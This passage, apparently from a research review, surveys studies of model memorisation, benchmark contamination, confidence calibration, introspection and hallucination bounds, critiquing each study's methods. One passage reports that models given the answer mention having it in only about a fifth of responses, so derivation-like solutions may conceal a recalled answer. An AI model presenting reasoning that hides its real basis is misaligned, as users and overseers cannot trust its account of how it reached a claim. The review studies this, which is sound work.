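Computer code is especially easy to disguise. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace often fails to rank a code snippet's true source first after someone renames the variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

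Training text can also contain a test problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these *semantic duplicates*. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its earlier training text, and used a language model to judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in a harder test taken from programming contests. None of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

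A model that has seen a duplicate of a test question isn't necessarily recalling it when it answers. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a test's questions, with worked answers, and tested it on both halves. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had seen and by 9 on those it hadn't. Remembering particular questions therefore added roughly 8 points, and the other 9 came from getting better at questions of that kind. On MuSR, a set of puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so remembering particular questions added almost nothing.

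The improvement mostly didn't carry over to related tests, so the researchers call it *shallow generalisation*. This is less certain for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test. Shallow generalisation falls somewhere between recall and reasoning, because the model has learned a trick that works on new questions, but only those from the same test.

### Changing the question

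Anyone who can question a model can run a *paired test*, even without access to its weights or training text. The tester first edits a question so that the right answer changes, and checks whether the model's response changes too, as it should. The tester then paraphrases the original question and checks that the response stays the same.

Suppose Maya buys 5 boxes of 12 rolls and gives away 9 rolls. She has 5 × 12 − 9 = 51 left, and the model answers 51. The edit changes 5 boxes to 6, which makes the correct answer 63. The paraphrase is "A box holds 12 rolls. After buying 5 boxes, Maya hands out 9 rolls. How many remain?"

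| Response to the edit | Response to the paraphrase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 51 | The model calculates |
| 51 | 51 | It recalls the answer whatever the wording, or overlooks the change |
| 51 | Another number | It recalls the answer to a particular wording |
| 63 | Another number | It calculates, but the new wording confused it |
| Another number | 51 | It notices the change but can't do the new sum, so it may have recalled the old answer |

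The second row shows why paraphrasing a question isn't enough to tell recall from reasoning. No model could derive Anya's employer, yet those trained on varied biographies could still name it when the question was reworded. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation narrowly, as reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly, which usually works only if the wording barely changes. Paraphrasing can detect memorisation in this sense, but not recall of a well-learned fact.

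Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran paired tests on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They used three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and only problems that a model had solved without any written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. Such an answer could come from memory or from a calculation within a single run. They then changed one number in each problem, usually by 1 or 2, or had another model paraphrase it. These are the results for the largest model, which has 32 billion weights:

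| | Gave the old answer after the edit | Answered the paraphrase correctly |
|---|---|---|
| English, without written reasoning | 32% | 81% |
| English, with written reasoning | 20% | 99% |
| Japanese, without | 47% | 85% |
| Japanese, with | 26% | 98% |
| Swahili, without | 37% | 83% |
| Swahili, with | 22% | 92% |

The researchers conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly work them out. The figures overstate memorisation for two reasons. About 10% of the edits left the right answer unchanged, so a model could give the old answer by reasoning correctly. The models also had ten attempts, and a small edit often changes the answer only slightly, so a rough guess could match the old answer by chance.

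The evidence for calculation is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted only how often the model repeated the old answer. In the example of Maya's rolls, answers of 63 and 58 would both count as not repeating 51. Some of the mistakes on paraphrases may also be unrelated to the wording. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so it would fail some of the selected problems even if asked them again in the same words.

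In the same study, the models rarely solved problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the competition in the OLMo example without written reasoning. This is further evidence against recall, because the 2024 answers were online before these models came out, and a model that had memorised them could have given them immediately.

Rewording can also change answers for reasons unrelated to memory. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a small model on easy science questions. Rewording turned 149 right answers into wrong ones, which might look like failed recall, but it also turned 102 wrong answers into right ones. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), GPT-4o answered 58.8% of a set of exam questions correctly in their original wording and 67.7% when they were paraphrased, though GPT-4o had written the paraphrases itself, which may have helped.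 A fair test would therefore count both the answers a model loses and those it gains.

A cleaner way to find recall is to leave out information that the model would need to work out the answer. *Reveree* (2026) did this with hacking puzzles in which the solver has to analyse a program to find a secret string. In one set, picoCTF, models could give secret strings after reading only the puzzle's description. An arbitrary string can't be deduced from a description, so the models must have remembered it. But renaming and paraphrasing the picoCTF puzzles changed the share that any model solved by at most 5 percentage points. In the other set, NYU-CTF, models showed minimal recall, but rewording the puzzles did reduce how many they solved. A paraphrase test alone could easily have missed the recall in picoCTF and overstated it in NYU-CTF.

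### Working towards a known answer

A model that remembers an answer could write reasoning that leads to it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, studied a related situation by putting the answer in the prompt. They used 158 Chinese puzzles, slightly altered from familiar ones. One is about how many corners a square has after one side is removed. The expected answer is four, but models often give five, presumably because in the familiar puzzle a corner is cut off.

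The researchers first gave each model the correct answer and had it write out reasoning. They then supplied this reasoning in later prompts, with more and more of the answer removed. Five models went through all the conditions:

| The prompt contains the puzzle and | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| The answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.9% |
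| Reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| Nothing else | 28.6% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise a drop of 26.9 points when the answer is masked. That figure compares an average over ten models with an average over five, and the prompt used for the first average contained no reasoning. With the same models and the same reasoning, the drop was 19 points.

In another experiment, the prompt contained an answer and reasoning that conflicted. Models answered correctly 56.6% of the time when the prompt gave the right answer with reasoning for the original puzzle, and 41.4% of the time when it gave the original puzzle's answer with the right reasoning. The gap was much larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 64.6% and 25.3%.

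The prompt included the answer, so the experiment measured how much models rely on an answer they have been given. A student with the answer key would probably use it too, so this does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the models' memory is tied to answers rather than to patterns of reasoning. The models also used the reasoning in the prompt, which doubled their accuracy compared with the puzzle alone, even when the answer was masked.

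In the experiment, when the prompt supplied the answer, the ten models mentioned having it in only about 20% of their responses on average. If models mention remembered answers just as rarely, a solution that reads like a derivation may have started from one.

### Signs that a model has seen a text

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Some methods need only the model's output. For example, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives a model the start of a text, collects several continuations, and measures how closely they resemble the real continuation. Other methods need the model's activations or the probabilities it assigns to words.

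In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to a model's activations to distinguish texts it had trained on from texts it hadn't. On one collection the ranking score reached 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. But the training texts there were older than the rest, so the probe may have partly detected their age. A comparison method that used only word counts did worse, but this doesn't rule out age as an explanation, because activations could reveal a text's age better than word counts do. When the researchers compared chat texts from a model's fine-tuning data with similar held-out texts, the best scores on the two collections they tested were only about 0.55 and 0.61.

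Dai and colleagues then separated what a layer's activations contain from what the model does with it. They used the model's loss on the correct next word, which is −log of the probability assigned to that word, and defined two scores for each layer:

D = loss from word frequencies alone − loss of a new probe on the activations

U = loss from word frequencies alone − loss of the model's own output step on the activations

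D measures how much information about the correct word a probe can read, and U measures how much of that information the model could already express. The researchers compared how training changed each score on mathematics problems in the training set and on similar problems outside it.

With ordinary fine-tuning, more passes over the data widened the difference in both scores. Two other methods, which mainly affected U, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, to draw out texts it has seen. With one of them, the change in U in the final layer was 0.18 to 0.20 higher for problems from the training set than for the others, which corresponds to making each correct word about 20% more probable. D showed no comparable difference, so the result of a test based on the model's output can change even when the activations contain no more information about the text than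 before.

The opposite happened in another experiment, where the researchers rewarded a model for reaching correct answers to particular problems without training it to reproduce the written solutions. Its behaviour on those problems changed, but tests based on word probabilities didn't get better at identifying the problems it had been trained on. This makes sense because a model can learn to reach an answer without making one particular written solution more probable.

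### Three measures, three verdicts

The result of a memorisation test can depend on the measure, even for a random string, which a model can only have memorised. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, planted strings such as "TEXTCAN-" followed by 16 random characters and "-END" in a model with 7 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material and checked whether it still remembered the strings. A rise in loss on a string suggests that the memory has weakened.

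| Case | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, whole secret | Strings recalled exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | Fell from 100% to 88% |
| B | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | Stayed at 100% |
| C | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | Stayed at 0% |

In case A, the model had trouble with the last token of the secret, but the first measure missed the damage because that token came after the first 20. In case B, about 99% of the change came from the introductory words before the secret. In case C, the model had only partly learned the strings. The secret as a whole became no easier and the model never produced one, even though the first measure suggested that its memory was improving.

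Fan and colleagues picked these cases after the fact from many runs on one model, so the cases don't show how often the measures disagree. The damage in case A was slight, since the model produced 58 of the 60 strings when given 16 attempts at each. Still, a study that reports only one of these measures could get the direction of an effect wrong.

### A probe that recognises the test

Probes could in principle show what a model is doing as it answers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses earlier work claiming that a single direction in the activations governs whether a model reasons or recalls. The paper accepts that such a direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. But it is harder to tell which of the two the model does when it answers. The experiment with the Chickasaw puzzles had the same problem.

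Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined this problem with three types of reasoning instead of recall and reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three tests:

- deductive questions, which require applying rules;
- inductive questions, about science, which are supposed to require generalising from observations;
- abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation of two events.

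A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but each type came from a different test, so the probe could have been detecting the test instead. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the questions. That goes too far, because in their data the source and the type of reasoning are the same label. Removing all linear traces of the source also removes those of the type, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected real differences in reasoning. The experiment does establish that 100% accuracy on such data is no evidence of different kinds of reasoning.

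Their attempt to change the model's behaviour is a fairer test. They pushed activations from one type of reasoning towards another and compared the effect with pushes in 20 random directions. The targeted push restored 40.0% accuracy on their measure, against an average of 31.7% for the random ones, but five of the random directions did at least as well. With so few random directions, the test could have missed a small real effect.

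A better experiment would keep the question the same. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the answer to a difficult sum and leave another copy to work it out, then compare their activations. A probe that could tell the copies apart on new sums could not be relying on the question's format.

### When a claim is both remembered and derivable

Most adults remember that 7 × 8 = 56 and could also work it out. The same may be true of a language model and many of its correct answers, so showing that it can work out an answer doesn't rule out recall. Suppose a model correctly answers 51 to a word problem about Maya buying boxes, then correctly answers 63 when the number of boxes is changed to 6. The second answer shows that it can do the sum, but it may still have recalled the first. Finding the original problem in the training text shows only that the model had an opportunity to memorise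 it.

Disabling one of the two routes has a similar weakness. If researchers remove the weights that recitation depends on, as in the curvature experiment, and the model still gives the same answer, then it can produce that answer another way. But it may have done so only because the usual route was gone. The two routes may also work together, with a remembered answer making a calculated one more probable.

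The clearest evidence comes from cases where recall and reasoning give different answers. Changing "n greater than 2" to "n greater than 1" in Fermat's Last Theorem makes the claim false, because 3² + 4² = 5². A model that still answers "true" is responding to the famous theorem rather than the altered version, while one that answers "false" has taken the change into account and may have checked an example.

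## Does a model know which of its claims it cannot back up?

If a model could identify which of its claims were poorly supported, it could warn users about them. To identify them, it might use information about how likely a claim is to be right, whether it recalled the claim or worked it out, and where the claim came from. People often know one of these things without the others. For example, a traveller may remember when the last train to Oxford leaves but not who told them.

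Most research concerns how likely a claim is to be right, since anyone with an answer key can check that.

### Measuring a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage. Researchers can also read off the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. Or they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True", a measure called *P(True)*. Finally, they can ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* puts a number on this. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates

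−Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the answers in group c. If all ten answers to a question name Marie Curie, in whatever words, the entropy is 0. If five name her and five name somebody else, it is 1 bit.

A model is well *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for other percentages. A badly calibrated model can still give higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model forecast its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine of the conjectures, or 10.3%. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, while forecasting 50% every time would have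 scored 0.25. Yet it settled three of the eight conjectures to which it gave 80% to 89%, and only two of the 42 to which it gave 50% to 59%. Its ranking would therefore have been useful for choosing a few conjectures to try.

Models that reason before answering state their confidence much more accurately than those that don't. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the rest. Of the percentages that the models without reasoning gave, 91.4% were multiples of five. Overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two of them had better Brier scores than the person who took the same test. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and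 newer models were not always better than older ones.

Models can state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six labs and found that 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. A provisional rescoring counted fewer answers as wrong and reduced this share to about half. The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reworded the request for a confidence score while keeping the answer the same, and found that between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed an 80% threshold.

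### Falsehoods that a model repeats every time

All of these measures can indicate confidence in a falsehood that the model has learned consistently, because they depend on the same weights as the answer. If training has strongly linked a subject to the wrong attribute, the wrong answer is probable, and repeated attempts will produce it again. The same link makes the model likely to say "yes" when asked whether that answer is true. A percentage that the model writes down is also generated from these weights, so it can be too high for the same reason.

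In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind. They sampled 15 further answers to every question that a model got wrong, and called an error *self-consistent* if all the answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The table gives ranking scores for how well several measures separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia questions. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

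| Measure, for Llama 3.1 8B | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. The drops for P(True) and the probe are more informative because the selection didn't guarantee them.

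A falsehood that a model always repeats is not necessarily a popular misconception. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's activations to the probe therefore raised its score on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.85. Tan and colleagues leave the cause of these errors open.

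Fine-tuning a model into an assistant may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that semantic entropy's ranking score fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after this training. In the fine-tuned models, 68.4% of the most confident errors were rigid, meaning that the model gave the same invented name in repeated samples. Newer models make such errors too. In the study that reworded its requests for confidence, all three extra samples supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

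Models are also biased towards their own answers. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received close to 0% confidence when a user had suggested them, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of what it just said is therefore a poor test. Presenting the claim as your own might give a more accurate result.

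### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that some errors are hard to detect because the model produces them in the same way as correct answers. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" may have stored nothing about her and picked a plausible city. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" has stored a strong link between Obama and Chicago, and has used it for the wrong question. (The paper's example of a *correct* answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so people seem to make this kind of mistake too.)

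The researchers had two models with 7 and 8 billion weights complete 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They tested how much each answer depended on the person named by blocking the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt, then measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer *associated* if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* if it was smaller. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

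Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. The activations at the name were about as strong, and disrupting them affected the predictions in a similar way. In a late layer, the activations at the last word differed greatly between prompts (their average similarity was about 0.2, where 1 means pointing in the same direction), presumably because they carried details about the person. For unassociated errors, the average similarity was about 0.5, as if the activations reflected little besides the form of the question.

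Measures that caught unassociated errors mostly failed on associated ones:

| Ranking score, for Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues then tried to teach Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned it to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It evidently could not tell associated errors from correct answers. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still declined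 only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

A model that could detect only unassociated errors would still catch most of its mistakes, because unassociated errors are far more common than associated ones. But associated errors are more common in answers about famous people, whom users probably ask about more often. They made up 14% of all answers about the people whose Wikipedia pages get the most views, compared with 1% for the least viewed.

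The paper concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. They still carry some information about correctness, since a ranking score of 0.69 is poor but clearly better than guessing. The way associated errors were selected also exaggerates their resemblance to correct answers, because an error counted as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. Still, the result fits the finding that a familiar name can suppress a refusal even when the model hasn't stored the requested fact.

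### Failures that a model doesn't report

Models carry usable signals about many of their failures, but they don't always put those signals into words. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 2,406 dictionary-style definitions in English or Chinese and asked for the word each one defined. They counted a word as a failure if the model missed it in all 21 attempts.

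The models had learned many of the words they failed to produce. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of "unilateralism", but it chose the right word whenever that word was among four options. When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Across all the English failures, the models found the word 61.6% of the time when given its first letter, 11.2% when they tried again without a hint, and 4.8% when given a wrong letter.

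In psychology, a *feeling of knowing* is a person's sense that they would recognise an answer they can't produce. Xia and colleagues measured something similar by asking the models, before each attempt, to rate from 0 to 100 their confidence that they could pick the word from four options. These ratings were no better than chance at predicting whether the model would produce the word. Four other measures did predict it, with ranking scores between 0.52 and 0.84: the entropy of twenty answers, P(True), a probe on the activations, and the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether it would recognise the word. However, none of them reliably separated words that a model could recognise but not produce from words that it couldn't recognise either.

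These measures may reflect how hard a word is, rather than anything particular to the model. The average failure rate of the other five models on a word predicted a model's failure better than any of the probes did. The results may also not extend from words to facts. The first-letter hint recovered only 2.0% of the answers to 300 questions that weren't about vocabulary.

Xia and colleagues recommend measuring a model rather than asking it. Their advice suits the six models they tested, all from 2024, but the correlation of 0.94 for reasoning models suggests that asking works much better for those models.

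A model's judgement of what it knows can also go out of date. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether they could answer various questions correctly and calculated

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

which has the same form as Hofweber and colleagues' formula for credence. In the Qwen2.5 models, this judgement depended most on activations about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work had located the recall of facts about one-third of the way through, so the judgement may be a later step that assesses what the model has found. J was almost useless in the smallest model, with a ranking score of 0.519, and fairly good in a model with 32 billion weights, with 0.819.

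Fu and colleagues then taught the models new facts by ordinary fine-tuning. All seven answered more questions correctly, but in six of them J became worse at predicting which answers would be right. Qwen2.5-3B went from 39% to 51% correct while its ranking score fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Some models now predicted that they would fail questions they got right, while larger ones tended to be overconfident. Further training on the judgement itself raised Qwen2.5-3B's ranking score to 0.790 and preserved nearly all of its new knowledge. A model's ability to judge what it knows is therefore partly separate from the knowledge itself, and developers who add facts without retraining that ability can leave the model worse at judging itself.

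A model seems to judge a recalled fact little better after stating it than before. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), asking for confidence after the answer instead of before it hardly improved calibration on trivia questions, and slightly worsened it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is what one would expect if the model can check such an answer only by recalling it again.

### Does memory inflate confidence?

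*Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) suggests that language models mistake recalled solutions for an ability to solve problems, which would mean they fail to notice that they are recalling. The paper compares them to a medical student who has memorised past cases and may feel ready to diagnose any patient, but then struggles with one who is slightly different.

They asked four models to invent tasks that they could do, in science, technology, engineering and medicine, and to confirm each one in a separate query. Another model replaced the technical terms in each task with related ones. The researchers then translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered any lists. Finally, each model had to solve the altered versions of its own tasks or declare them infeasible. The score is

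MIRAGE = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[F(Pⱼ(τᵢ)) = 0],

where τᵢ is one of m tasks, Pⱼ(τᵢ) is one of its n variants, and F is 1 if the model calls a task feasible and 0 if it doesn't. The bracket counts 1 for every variant that the model calls infeasible, so MIRAGE is simply the share of variants it turns down. With 34 tasks per field and three variants of each, every model faced 102 variants per field and 408 in total.

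Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.46, Mistral Large 0.58, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both 0.79. The highest score in any field was 0.96, for Mistral Large in science. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had based their confidence on memorised solutions.

That conclusion holds only if the variants are as solvable as the originals, which is doubtful. The models were told to invent difficult tasks "just the right side of your feasibility boundary", so a small change could easily make a task too hard for them. Changing numbers by 15% can also break a problem, for example if a list of probabilities no longer adds up to 1. The researchers checked only 10% of the variants by hand.

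Even if every variant was solvable, the models may not have memorised anything. To confirm an original task, a model only had to write "feasible", but to accept a variant it also had to give a solution. A model might overconfidently call a task feasible, then not accept it when it also has to solve it. Giving the models their original tasks again in the final format would have tested this. The paper's figures also seem to contain a mistake. A second measure counts how often a model gives different verdicts on versions of the same task, and Claude's overall score on it, 0.32, is lower than its score in any of the four fields, which is impossible for an average. The study shows that these models were inconsistent about what they could do, but not that memorisation was the reason.

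### When and where a model learned a fact

A model would have good reason to doubt a claim if it could tell that the claim came from a joke rather than a textbook. Ordinary training doesn't record where a claim came from, but it may leave a trace of when the model learned it.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced the names with aliases, such as "sjdhf" or "prickly cyan mouse". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. Then they asked the model new questions about the aliases and averaged the activations for each group. Along one direction in the activations, the six averages lay in the order of training. A probe could distinguish aliases in the first group from those in the last more than 90% of the time, even for aliases that hadn't been used to fit it.

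The model can use this trace. In a version with two groups, the researchers fine-tuned the model to say which group an alias came from, and it answered correctly for 79.8% of new aliases. Nobody has shown that a model uses the trace without such training.

It is also unclear what the trace measures. Retraining on a group moved that group's average to the most recent end, which suggests that the trace measures recency. But training on a group for longer moved its average in the same direction, and names the model had seen were further in that direction than names it hadn't, so the trace may partly reflect familiarity. The trace survived 30 more rounds of training on all the groups mixed together, though the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. Controlling for simple measures of the model's confidence did not remove it.

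The trace is much weaker for individual statements. When every person appeared in both stages of training but with different questions in each, a probe correctly identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time. Knowing when a model learned a claim would also not reveal who made it or whether they were reliable.

Models have better information about sources within a conversation. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. When told to trust relevant documents and given "The capital of France is Tokyo", a model answers "Tokyo" and credits the document. If the document is about snow instead, it answers "Paris" and credits its own knowledge.

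To find out how the models produced these reports, the researchers altered the activations that a model stores as it reads. Replacing the document's activations after the model had answered never changed the report, so the model wasn't rereading the document. Next, they took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the activations for the question and answer from one run to the other. The report then always matched the run that the activations came from. The models were therefore using information stored while they answered.

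This doesn't make the reports accurate. If the document states that Paris is the capital of France, the model names the document as its source, although it could have given the same answer without it. The trace may record only that a relevant document was available.

Over a longer conversation, models can lose track of who said what. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six models on word pairs where either the user supplied the second word or the model made it up. When asked straight away, the models correctly identified all of their own words. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words and 38% of their own. That averages 57%, where guessing would give 50%, so the models were mostly just biased towards crediting the user. Their confidence no longer depended on whether they were right.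 A model that makes up a fact early in a conversation may therefore later treat it as something the user said.

### Claims a model makes about itself

A model's name and maker are arbitrary facts, so it has to learn them from its training text, usually during fine-tuning, or read them in its prompt. A model fine-tuned on conversations with another company's chatbot could learn the wrong name and give it with complete confidence.

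The date when a model's training text ends is slightly different, because the model could try to estimate it from the latest events it remembers. But people keep writing about events for years, so the training text covers the last few months before the cutoff thinly, and the estimate would probably be too early. If the model gives an exact date, it most likely learned or read a sentence stating it. That claim may well be true, but it is still memorised, and has to be checked against the developer's records.

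Claims about inner states, such as "I was unsure about that" or "I remembered this from a textbook", sound more like observations, but a model could produce them without observing anything, because its training text is full of people saying such things. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a report to count as introspection in a strong sense. The model must have *privileged access*, meaning that the report depends on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could predict from the input alone. The report must also come from a representation *of* those states. Access alone isn't enough, because a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very reliable without representing its own states.

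Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some of the labelled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but for one set of labels it could have relied on the meaning of the sentences instead of sensing its own activations. The sentences described good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her, and the labels largely followed that difference. When Singh and colleagues broke this connection, accuracy fell almost to what the model would have got by always choosing the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the input words, before the model had processed them, did at least as well as the model.

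An experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues bears more directly on memorised claims. Models had to predict how strongly their stored knowledge (Paris is the capital of France) would compete with a false statement in the prompt (it is Rome). They chose correctly among three options in 42% to 54% of cases. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right in 50% to 57%. The models could therefore have based their predictions on how well known the places were, without examining their own internal states.

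In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Sometimes it did, which seems to require privileged access. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B noticed some of the real injections and rarely reported one when nothing had changed, but they often reported one when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama did little better than guessing, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models seem to have detected something odd without recognising it as a change to their activations.

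Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model from the original experiment, and they don't conclude that models are unable to introspect. They also mention more favourable evidence from a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices by giving each factor a randomly chosen importance. The models could then report those importances accurately. The models can't have been repeating a sentence from their training text, but they may have stored a fact about themselves during fine-tuning and recalled it later, without observing how they made any particular choice.

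## How far can a model's unverified assertions be relied on?

A model that can't tell which of its claims are unsupported will sometimes assert plausible falsehoods, which researchers call *hallucinations*. Theorists have calculated a minimum hallucination rate for arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived this minimum in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, using Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much one hasn't seen yet. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, 200 of them of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next sighting is a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the training documents state a fact that appears in no other, about 20% of further documents will state a fact that the model has never seen.

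A model that predicts text well must give some probability to these unseen facts. The proof concerns models whose predictions are calibrated, which is different from stating accurate confidence. If a calibrated model gives a group of statements the same probability, that probability must match their average frequency in real text. Such a model gives about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

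For at least 99% of the training sets one could draw, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that n is 100 million, M is 0.20, miscalibration is 0.02, and there are 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact. The minimum is then 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.0007, so at least 17.6% of the model's statements of this kind must be false.

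The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and at most one arbitrary fact per document. It also assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the rest. Real text doesn't meet these conditions. Falsehoods in the training text would presumably add errors, so assuming there are none makes the minimum conservative. The condition on likelihood is more restrictive, because some facts follow patterns. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn this and need not make as many mistakes.

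The minimum also doesn't apply to facts that appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala noted that most published articles appear in many lists and indexes, so they found no statistical reason for models to invent references, although models were notorious for it. The problem does seem to be fixable. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that a Stanford study found the newest models hardly ever invent references.

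### Producing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of every kind by linking two tasks, producing valid statements and judging whether statements are valid. In their imaginary test, half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked evenly from all plausible errors. The model acts as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

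error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to all the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training distribution.

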